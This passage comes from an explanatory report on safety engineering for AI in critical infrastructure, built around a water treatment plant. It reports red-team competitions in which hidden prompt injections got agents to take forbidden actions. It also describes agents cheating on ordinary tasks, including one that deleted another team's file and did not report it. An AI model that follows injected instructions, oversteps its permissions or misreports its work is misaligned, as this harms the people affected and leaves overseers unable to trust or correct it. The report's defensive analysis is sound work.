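| Defenders' report, and a joint replay of the attack | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Summary of findings and repair plan sent to the regulator | 8 weeks after the regulator accepts the two reports |

The repair plan must give the root cause of each finding, the proposed remedy, its expected completion date and the people responsible. In the joint replay, attackers and defenders go through each step together, which can show the defenders which warnings they missed.

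The plan can therefore arrive 18 weeks or more after the attack ends. If the water company followed this timetable and its supplier updated the controller every three months, the supplier would replace the tested version before the plan arrived. Critical findings need a faster response, such as returning to manual dosing the day they are discovered.

The regulation does not require testers to repeat a successful attack after the firm has made a repair. This is a serious omission because a repair may stop the exact attack in the report but not a close variant. The water company should ask the same testers to try again, with freedom to change their method, and should rerun its ordinary tests in case the repair has made the controller perform worse in storms.

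At the end of the test, the regulator issues an attestation. Its required contents include the dates, the functions tested, any use of internal testers and the length of the attack, but not whether the attack succeeded. The regulator sees the findings in a separate report, but a customer who saw only the attestation would learn little more than that a test took place.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

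Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a control-room assistant to pass on a false instruction, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed at most about 1% of the time. That may sound safe, but an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

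With p at 0.01 and k at 100, the result is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest believable success rate | Attacker's chance with 10 tries | With 100 tries | With 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 100 tries, the success rate per try must be no more than about 0.05/100, or 1 in 2,000. Testers would need about 6,000 attempts without a success to show that. Limiting the number of tries may be easier. If the assistant locks an account after ten suspicious messages, and the attacker has only one account, the original 300 attempts are already enough to show that the attacker's chance is at most about 10%.

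As with storms, it is doubtful that the attempts are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may amount to only a few independent trials. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The bound also covers only the kind of attempt that the testers made. If they typed all 300 messages into the assistant themselves, the test doesn't show how it would handle a false instruction hidden in a maintenance manual.

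An attack also changes the calculation behind the plant's safety target, which assumes one dangerous setting a year. Someone who took over the controller could make it propose 100 in little more than eight hours. If the limiter still let through one in 1,000 and the analyser still missed one in 10 of those, the chance of a dangerous dose would be

100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/100

That is 100 times what the target allows for a year. An attacker who could falsify readings from the muddiness sensor that the controller and the limiter share would do even better. A red team can find that weakness but cannot estimate how many attacks the plant will face each year.

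### Results from large exercises

The largest published exercises test AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the testing company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as one in which a medical assistant must not reveal another patient's records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

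Participants got the agent to take a forbidden action in 4.2% of sessions when they addressed it directly, and in 36.8% when they hid instructions in material it read, such as a web page or a log file. The second route is more worrying for an operator, because a maintenance assistant has to read documents that other people wrote.

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of settings with one attempt per setting, and most came close to 100% with ten. These attacks were already known to work on some model, so an attacker starting from nothing would succeed less often. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, including two models that had not been in the competition. A second AI model may therefore be a poor safeguard against an attack that has worked on the first.

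In a follow-up that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, the attacker this time had to make the agent do harm and also hide it from its user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, and the organisers regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that participants were not running out of workable attacks.

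Newer models also fail. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in a competition that ended on 27 November 2026, 0.3% of attack attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and 11.4% succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. The tasks change from one competition to the next, so these rates don't show how much models have improved.

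A smaller exercise in medicine relied more on participants' expertise than on their number. In *Red Teaming ChatGPT in Medicine to Yield Real-World Insights on Model Behavior* (2025), Chang and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, who wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations. The researchers put each prompt to four versions of ChatGPT. Medically trained reviewers checked the 1,504 answers for problems of safety, privacy, accuracy and bias, and judged 20.1% inappropriate. Because participants were looking for failures, patients asking ordinary questions might see a lower rate.

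Newer versions gave inappropriate answers in 21.5% of the cases that the oldest version got right. A hospital that had tested the oldest version and then upgraded would have been relying on test results that no longer held. These models are now old, but the finding is relevant to every later update.

### Agents that cheat without an attacker

An AI agent can also break rules when nobody is attacking it. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

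| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Strictly speaking, this is a benchmark, because every model gets the same scenarios and no tester adapts to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores could easily change. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

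The results give operators a reason to add scenarios without an attacker. The water company might tell an agent to reduce the number of chlorine alarms and see whether the agent improves the dosing or widens the alarm limits. The company also could not rely on a low cheating score to predict resistance to attack. Google's newest models cheated more often than the leading models but were among the strongest against hidden instructions.

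Cheating can also make the red team's evidence unreliable. UK AISI, the British institute that sponsored the 2025 competition, warns that cheating can make tests overstate what a model can do, and its staff review results by hand. An AI attacker might report a break-in it had faked, so someone should check that the simulated pump's dose actually changed.

### The charge of theatre

Critics argue that red-teaming can reassure the public without making anything safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed published exercises and research and found wide differences in purpose, in what was tested, in the testers' resources and in what organisations did with the results. They consider red-teaming valuable, but think that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can announce that experts spent weeks attacking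 its product but not disclose what they found or whether anything changed as a result.

Defenders of red-teaming reply that it finds real faults that other tests miss. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025), which draws on Microsoft's own exercises, accepts that the work of securing an AI system is never complete and recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive. On this view, red-teaming serves more to find faults than to certify that a system is safe.

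Both sides have a point. A successful attack proves that a fault exists and usually shows where to start repairing it, but a failed attack shows only that these testers did not get in with the access and time they had. Successes rose steadily during the 2026 competition, so a shorter exercise would have missed many working attacks, which supports the critics on certificates. The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models supports the defenders, because a buyer could use it. It is fair to call red-teaming theatre when a company offers a clean result as proof of safety, but much less fair when the company publishes what failed and what it repaired.

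A legal duty to "conduct red-teaming" would allow either kind. A company could meet it with one afternoon of attempts by its own sales engineers. An effective mandate has to specify which attackers the testers must imitate, the minimum time and access they get, and who chooses the testers. It also has to specify who receives the full report, how soon the company must repair a serious fault, and which changes to the system require a new exercise. DORA covers most of this for banks, but not which changes require a new exercise.

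DORA also has no pass mark, with good reason. The exercise is meant to help a firm learn, and a firm that could lose its licence over the number of findings would have reason to hire lenient testers. But a regulator can act on the worst findings without penalising a firm for how many there are. At the water plant, it could require the learned controller to stay off until the testers had retried every critical attack and failed each time.

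## Building fail-safes and fallback modes

A water treatment plant needs another way to dose the water when its learned controller is off. The operator should choose this fallback before the plant opens, because staff won't have time to design one when something goes wrong. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and to write down how staff can bypass or replace the AI. They add that connecting AI to an existing plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail, so operators also need to revise their emergency procedures.

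### Stop, slow down or hand over

An operator can respond to a fault by stopping the process, running it in a reduced mode or handing it to conventional control.

| Response | At the water plant | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Close the outlet and supply the town from the storage tank | The tank runs dry after six hours |
| Reduced mode | Halve the flow and allow the learned controller only a narrow range of doses | The controller may be wrong within that range as well |
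| Conventional control | A program with fixed rules sets the dose from the flow and muddiness | It wastes chlorine, and its rules may not suit a severe storm |

Stopping a factory press is nearly always safe, but cutting off a town's water creates other dangers. Hospitals need water for dialysis and cleaning, and firefighters need it in the hydrants. Dirty groundwater can also seep into the mains through cracks when the pressure falls. Closing the outlet is therefore a safe state for six hours at most. Before the tank empties, the company needs another way to dose, or it must supply underdosed water and tell people to boil it. Boiling kills bacteria but does not fix an overdose of chlorine. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers must choose between the other two responses.

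Where stopping a system is safe, staff still need a control that stops it. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The update reactivated a disused function on that server, which kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million unintended trades and lost over $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old function there as well.

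Knight's software was conventional, but a learned trading system could send unintended orders just as fast. The Commission fined Knight $12 million under a rule already in force, which requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset limits. Since January 2018, EU rules have also required trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Preset limits are the better protection because cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. When Knight stopped, it held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy.

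### A monitor and a simple backup

The water plant's limiter works like a preset limit, but it can only block a dose and cannot supply a better one. Under runtime assurance, a monitor watches the learned controller and switches control to a simple backup while the backup can still recover the situation.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which engineers know as F3269, sets out this arrangement for drones. ASTM is an international standards body. Its design surrounds the untrusted component with four trusted ones:

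- an input manager, which rejects impossible readings and checks whether the rest are consistent with each other;
- a safety monitor, which continuously evaluates the untrusted component's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both;
- a switch, which passes on exactly one set of commands at a time;
- a recovery function, which is the backup.

Only these four must meet the level of assurance the safety assessment requires. At the water plant, the backup could be 200 lines of code that look up a dose in a table based on the water's flow rate and muddiness. Like the limiter, it would need its own sensors.

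The best-known example is the ground-collision system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, which leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then flies the aircraft clear and returns control. In ASTM's scheme, the pilot is the untrusted component, because even a licensed pilot can occasionally black out or become disoriented.

The design also helps with software updates, which otherwise cast doubt on much of the earlier test evidence. ASTM expects makers to be able to upgrade the untrusted component after certification with few changes to the approval, since the evidence for the trusted parts still holds. But if a new version of the water controller proposed ten dangerous settings a year instead of one, ten times as many would get past the same safeguards. ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component.

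### Where to set the switch

F3269 uses two limits. The system must never cross the outer limit, and the backup takes over at the inner one. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the system to detect the problem, switch to the backup and complete the recovery before it reaches the outer limit.

Suppose a jet flying at 200 metres per second is in a 30-degree dive, losing 100 metres of height every second. If the monitor and switch take 1.5 seconds, the jet drops 150 metres before the recovery starts. A hard pull-up takes about another 140 metres. With 50 metres in reserve, the switch to the backup has to begin at about 340 metres above the ground. In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, about 120 metres is enough. The threshold therefore has to change with the aircraft's speed and dive angle, and ASTM recommends extra margin for changing thresholds because the calculation may be imprecise.

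A very large margin also causes trouble. The system would keep taking control from a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and the pilot would soon want it off. ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between controllers. At the water plant, the monitor could wait for an hour of steady readings before returning control to the learned controller.

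The protection extends only to conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the backup can recover from it. Suppose the plant's monitor works up to a muddiness of 200 units, but engineers have verified the backup's table of doses only up to 80. In a storm that reaches 120, the monitor can detect a bad dose, but the backup has no verified dose to replace it, so the monitor can only close the outlet. The learned controller was also trained on data from few storms, so it and the backup may both become unreliable in the same weather. To extend the protection, the company would have to pay chemists to work out and check doses for very muddy water.

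The 2021 edition of ASTM's practice was still active in June 2026 and is due for review this year under ASTM's five-year cycle. When the committee wrote it, there was no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with components of this kind. The practice may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. It calls for designers to quantify delays but doesn't give the figures, so a water company that used the design would have to set its own bounds.

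### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check the inputs instead, and raise an alarm when the readings look unlike the training data. One method measures how far a set of readings lies from the nearest training examples. Another trains several models and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Both can catch unusual combinations that limits on individual readings would miss, such as very muddy water at low flow, when the river is normally clear.

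Such a detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is only loosely related to danger. The controller may handle a strange input well or make a mistake on an ordinary one. The detector can also be wrong about which inputs are unfamiliar. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than those photographs.

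Alarms are hard to use when the events they detect are rare. Only about 120 of the water plant's 105,000 decisions a year fall in storms. A detector that flags 90% of storm decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 108 useful alarms and 1,050 false ones, so more than nine in ten would be false. The company could require three alarms in a row before acting, but at one decision every five minutes this would add ten minutes to the response. A false alarm does little harm if it only switches the plant to a good backup for an hour, but the company could not tolerate about three false alarms a day if each one closed the outlet.

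### The time budget at the water plant

Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among their five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. The operator should instead measure from when the fault first affects the process, so that the total includes any delay in detection.

After dosing, the plant's water spends 30 minutes in a contact tank while the chlorine kills bacteria. An analyser at the tank's entrance takes a reading every five minutes and detects a fault only after three bad readings in a row, so detection takes up to 15 minutes. The outlet valve then takes two minutes to close.

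| Step | Automatic closure | Closure after a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the bad dose | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Deciding what to do | None | 20 minutes |
| Closing the valve | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 17 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Compared with the 30 minutes available | 13 minutes to spare | 7 minutes too late |

At 600 cubic metres an hour, a delay of seven minutes would send 70 cubic metres of badly dosed water towards the town. The valve should therefore close automatically. The storage tank then allows several hours for a person to decide when to reopen it. The position of the analyser is just as important. If it sampled only at the outlet, bad water would flow out for the full 17 minutes, about 170 cubic metres in total. The company needs a sampling point at the tank's entrance as well as the one at the outlet.

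The 30 minutes would also be shorter at higher demand. On a hot evening, the flow might reach 900 cubic metres an hour, and the water would cross the tank in 20 minutes, leaving three minutes to spare. Above about 1,060 cubic metres an hour, even automatic closure would be too late. Some water crosses any tank faster than average, so engineers should base the time budget on the fastest water.

### When the fallback causes the harm

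On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. In doing so, the car dragged her about six metres (20 feet).

Pulling over is a safe fallback when nobody is under the car, but Cruise's software began the manoeuvre without establishing that. The company later recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after certain collisions. A fallback needs its own hazard analysis to identify when the "safe" action would be dangerous. At the water plant, for example, closing the outlet would be dangerous during a large fire.

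Cruise's early reports to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise later paid the regulator a $1.5 million penalty. In a settlement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted filing a false report and paid another $500,000. The omission also delayed a warning to other companies whose cars pull over after a crash, which had reason to check their own software.

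In December 2025, too many Waymo cars needed the same fallback at once. A power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from the company first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that the surge of requests created a backlog. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that social media videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

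A backlog of this kind grows quickly. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 2,400 an hour. If 3,000 requests arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits half an hour. The waiting cars block the street even though none of them has failed.

Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller outages, and the company says it dated from early deployment, when there was more reason for caution. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on staff but also removes some of their checks. Waymo's account does not include the number of stalled cars or the length of the delays. Any fallback that relies on a shared pool of people can develop a backlog when many systems need help at once. A supplier that promised telephone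 help to 200 water plants would face a similar queue after one faulty update.

### Testing the safeguards

Fallbacks can lie unused for years, so their faults stay hidden unless someone looks for them. In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose and record whether the plant reaches a safe state and how long it takes. On a copy of the water plant, they could:

- freeze the muddiness reading at a normal value during a simulated storm;
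- cut the controller's power halfway through a change of dose;
- delay the analyser's messages by ten minutes;
- disable the backup just as the monitor switches to it.

The last test checks one of ASTM's requirements, which is that designers detect and handle failures in the trusted components themselves.

Testing faults in combination can reveal failures that testing them separately would miss. A ten-minute message delay raises the response time from 17 minutes to 27, which still fits within the normal 30. A busy evening cuts the available time to 20 minutes, which is still enough for a 17-minute response. If both happen together, bad water leaves the plant for seven minutes. Thirty possible faults make 435 pairs, so engineers usually automate the tests in a simulator and repeat the worst cases on real hardware.

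Physical parts also wear out. A valve that has seized open looks like a healthy one until someone tries to close it, so staff carry out proof tests, in which they operate the safeguard at fixed intervals and repair it if it has failed. If λ is the rate of failures that nothing else would reveal and T is the time between tests, then

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

The chance that the part has already failed is zero just after a test and rises to about λT just before the next. An emergency could come at any point in between, so the average chance of failure is λT/2. The formula holds when λT is small and the test finds every fault.

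The plant's analyser misses one dangerous dose in 10, as it would if it failed unnoticed once in five years and staff tested it once a year (0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1). Monthly tests would cut this to about one in 120. In the design where the controller and limiter share a muddiness sensor, monthly tests would bring the plant from 51 times its target down to about four times. A second analyser of the same model would bring it down only to nine times, and would probably cost more.

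The average is higher if the test is incomplete. Suppose the yearly test finds only 80% of the analyser's hidden faults, and the rest stay until an overhaul every ten years. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 / 2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 / 2, or 0.28, and more frequent testing cannot bring it below 0.2. Testing can also introduce faults. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators found that valves on the emergency feedwater system were closed, probably because staff had shut them for a test two days earlier and not reopened them.

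The formula does not apply to mistakes in software. A wrong entry in the backup's dosing table is there from the first day, and a monthly test that always uses the same muddiness reading would miss it every time.

### Whether verified backups are getting cheaper

A mathematical proof can rule out some software mistakes for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Writing the proof was expensive, however, and few makers of water equipment could have paid for a project like seL4, an operating-system kernel verified in 2009. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), that work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

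Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The project took a few weeks. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts its output at a billion lines of proof, which no person has to read because a proof checker verifies them automatically.

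A second project is closer to what a plant would need. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. They found 11 bugs, some of which would have crashed the kernel. The result is not directly comparable with seL4 because the two proofs cover different properties, but that difference does not explain such a large drop in effort. The project still needed expert work. The two researchers planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

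A 200-line dosing program is far smaller than either kernel, so a proof that it never commands a dose outside its table should now be affordable for a supplier, which can spread the cost over many plants. Verification of the surrounding software is also advancing. The Anthropic proofs assume a RISC-V processor, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete Linux program on the much more widely used x86 processors. For small controllers, *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes verified firmware, though the interpreter that runs it still lacked a proof.

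Each proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A backup that always set the chlorine dose to zero could still be proved never to crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes stating what the program should do and modelling its surroundings. They work for a company that sells verification, but the dosing table supports their point, since only chemists who know the river can judge whether the doses in the table are right.

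The proofs also depend on a model of the hardware, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard model they used. EconoTimes notes that the proofs for the 123 libraries cover single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory and do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

The most serious gap for a backup is that many proofs show what a program will never do without showing that it will do anything. The xv6 proof specifies which outputs are allowed but does not guarantee any output. A backup with the same kind of proof could produce no output when the monitor switched to it, and the town would still get no chlorine. The water company would need a separate proof that the backup responds in time, and would still have to test the sensor, pump and valve every month.

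## Human oversight and its limits

Even if the proof for a backup system has no errors, someone still needs to notice when the river has changed and the system's dosing table no longer suits it. Rules for AI in critical sectors usually give this kind of work to a human overseer, who can approve each action in advance, supervise the system with the power to intervene, or review its decisions afterwards.

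| Form of oversight | What the person does | Decisions it suits at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Agrees before anything happens | Changing the chlorine target, installing an update, reopening the outlet |
| Supervision | Watches the AI act and steps in if necessary | Routine dosing, with automatic safeguards |
| Review | Studies the records later | Slow trends, such as overdosing at night |

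Approval, which seems to give the most control, works better for infrequent decisions that can wait. The water plant's controller makes 288 decisions a day, and checking them at one minute each would take almost five hours. Only one decision in 105,000 is dangerous, so an operator who approved every dose without looking would be right 99.999% of the time but would also approve the dangerous ones.

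### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
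- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, but the article mostly leaves open what form oversight takes. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no test of how often overseers catch errors.

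In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing this bias. For example, a provider can design a clear screen for a water company, but the company decides how many screens one person watches overnight.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before staff notice them. Where AI only makes recommendations, staff can review them through the plant's existing change-approval procedure. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest involving a person at predefined points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold, rather than at every action.

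### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the seconds before the crash.

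| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing the record of her movement at each switch |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
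| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds its first alert |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator during that second, but the car gave her no warning. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down.

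The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop properly monitoring a system that seldom fails. The research it reviewed consistently finds that humans are "very poor" at this kind of monitoring and detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its human overseer less effective.

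Uber had also weakened other protections. About five months before the crash, it had begun testing with one operator per car instead of two. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

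One crash cannot show how often overseers fail, and this operator was breaking a company ban on phones. Experiments with people who are paying attention give a better idea of the extent of automation bias.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the readers were correct about 80% of the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) gives their accuracy when it was wrong:

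| Readers | Correct despite wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

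Warning people about automation bias may not be enough. *Responsible Use* also describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI. Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias is therefore weak protection by itself.

People and AI can nevertheless work well together. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, AI helped doctors less. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the doctors who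 had it missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

### Whether using AI erodes skill

An overseer also has to be able to do the job when the AI is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The doctors then used it on some days and not on others. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

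Chance alone is unlikely to explain the decline, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The decline persisted after adjustment for age and sex, though other differences may have remained. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

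A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
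|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse without AI than it had at the start. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, published in 2026, in which detection without AI did not decline.

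These results do not refute the Polish finding, because the Norwegian team tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline limited to very small growths. A lasting loss of skill looks less likely than it did in 2025, but a temporary one remains possible.

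A temporary loss would still matter at the water plant, where an operator would take over suddenly after months of automatic dosing. The operator would also have had far less recent practice than the doctors in either study, who kept examining patients throughout.

### A thousand false alarms

An alarm could spare the operator from watching every dose. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous settings and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If s is the share of dangerous settings it catches, f the share of safe settings it flags and b the share of all settings that are dangerous, then

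share of alarms that are true = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If one of 105,000 decisions a year is a dangerous setting, the system raises an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 1,050 false ones a year. That is about three alarms a day, and about 1,100 for each true one. An operator could go a year without a true alarm, and would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. If each check takes ten minutes, checking the false alarms takes 175 hours a year.

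For this reason, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. A supplier's claim of "95% detection and 1% false alarms" is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how rare the dangerous event is. For one alarm in ten to be true, the system could falsely flag no more than about one safe setting in 12,000.

A second sensor could bring the plant close to that. Suppose the alarm sounds only when two checks both flag a setting as dangerous, and each check has the original error rates. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about 10 a year, and the system still catches 90% of dangerous settings. If both checks use the same muddiness reading, the improvement could be much smaller.

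### An oversight procedure for the water plant

The water company should first decide what the operator can see and do in the time available. Because the outlet valve closes automatically, the operator's job is to find the cause and decide when to reopen the valve. The operator has several hours to do this. For that decision, the screen should show the doses of the past few hours, the reason for the closure and readings from sensors that the controller does not use.

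The operator on shift also needs authority to stop the controller without calling a manager, and a written assurance that the company will not punish an honest mistake. Two buttons would help, one to switch dosing to the backup and one to close the outlet, since a full stop is safe only until the town's tank runs dry.

A company should limit alarms to a number that staff can investigate properly, perhaps two a week, and each alarm should include instructions on what the operator should check. If there are more alarms than the limit allows, engineers should fix the alarm instead of asking staff to try harder.

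Each operator could dose by hand for one shift a month, with the limiter and analyser still on, and practise handling storms on a simulator. CISA and its partners recommend teaching staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including their own senses. At the plant, operators could do this by testing a water sample for chlorine with a hand-held kit.

Finally, the company has to measure whether operators are right when they override the system. Real dangerous settings are too rare for this, so trainers would mix invented ones into simulator sessions. Suppose an operator sees 20 dangerous settings and 40 safe ones, all with alarms, and overrides 15 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the safe ones. The operator caught 75% of the dangerous settings, and 60% of the overrides were right.

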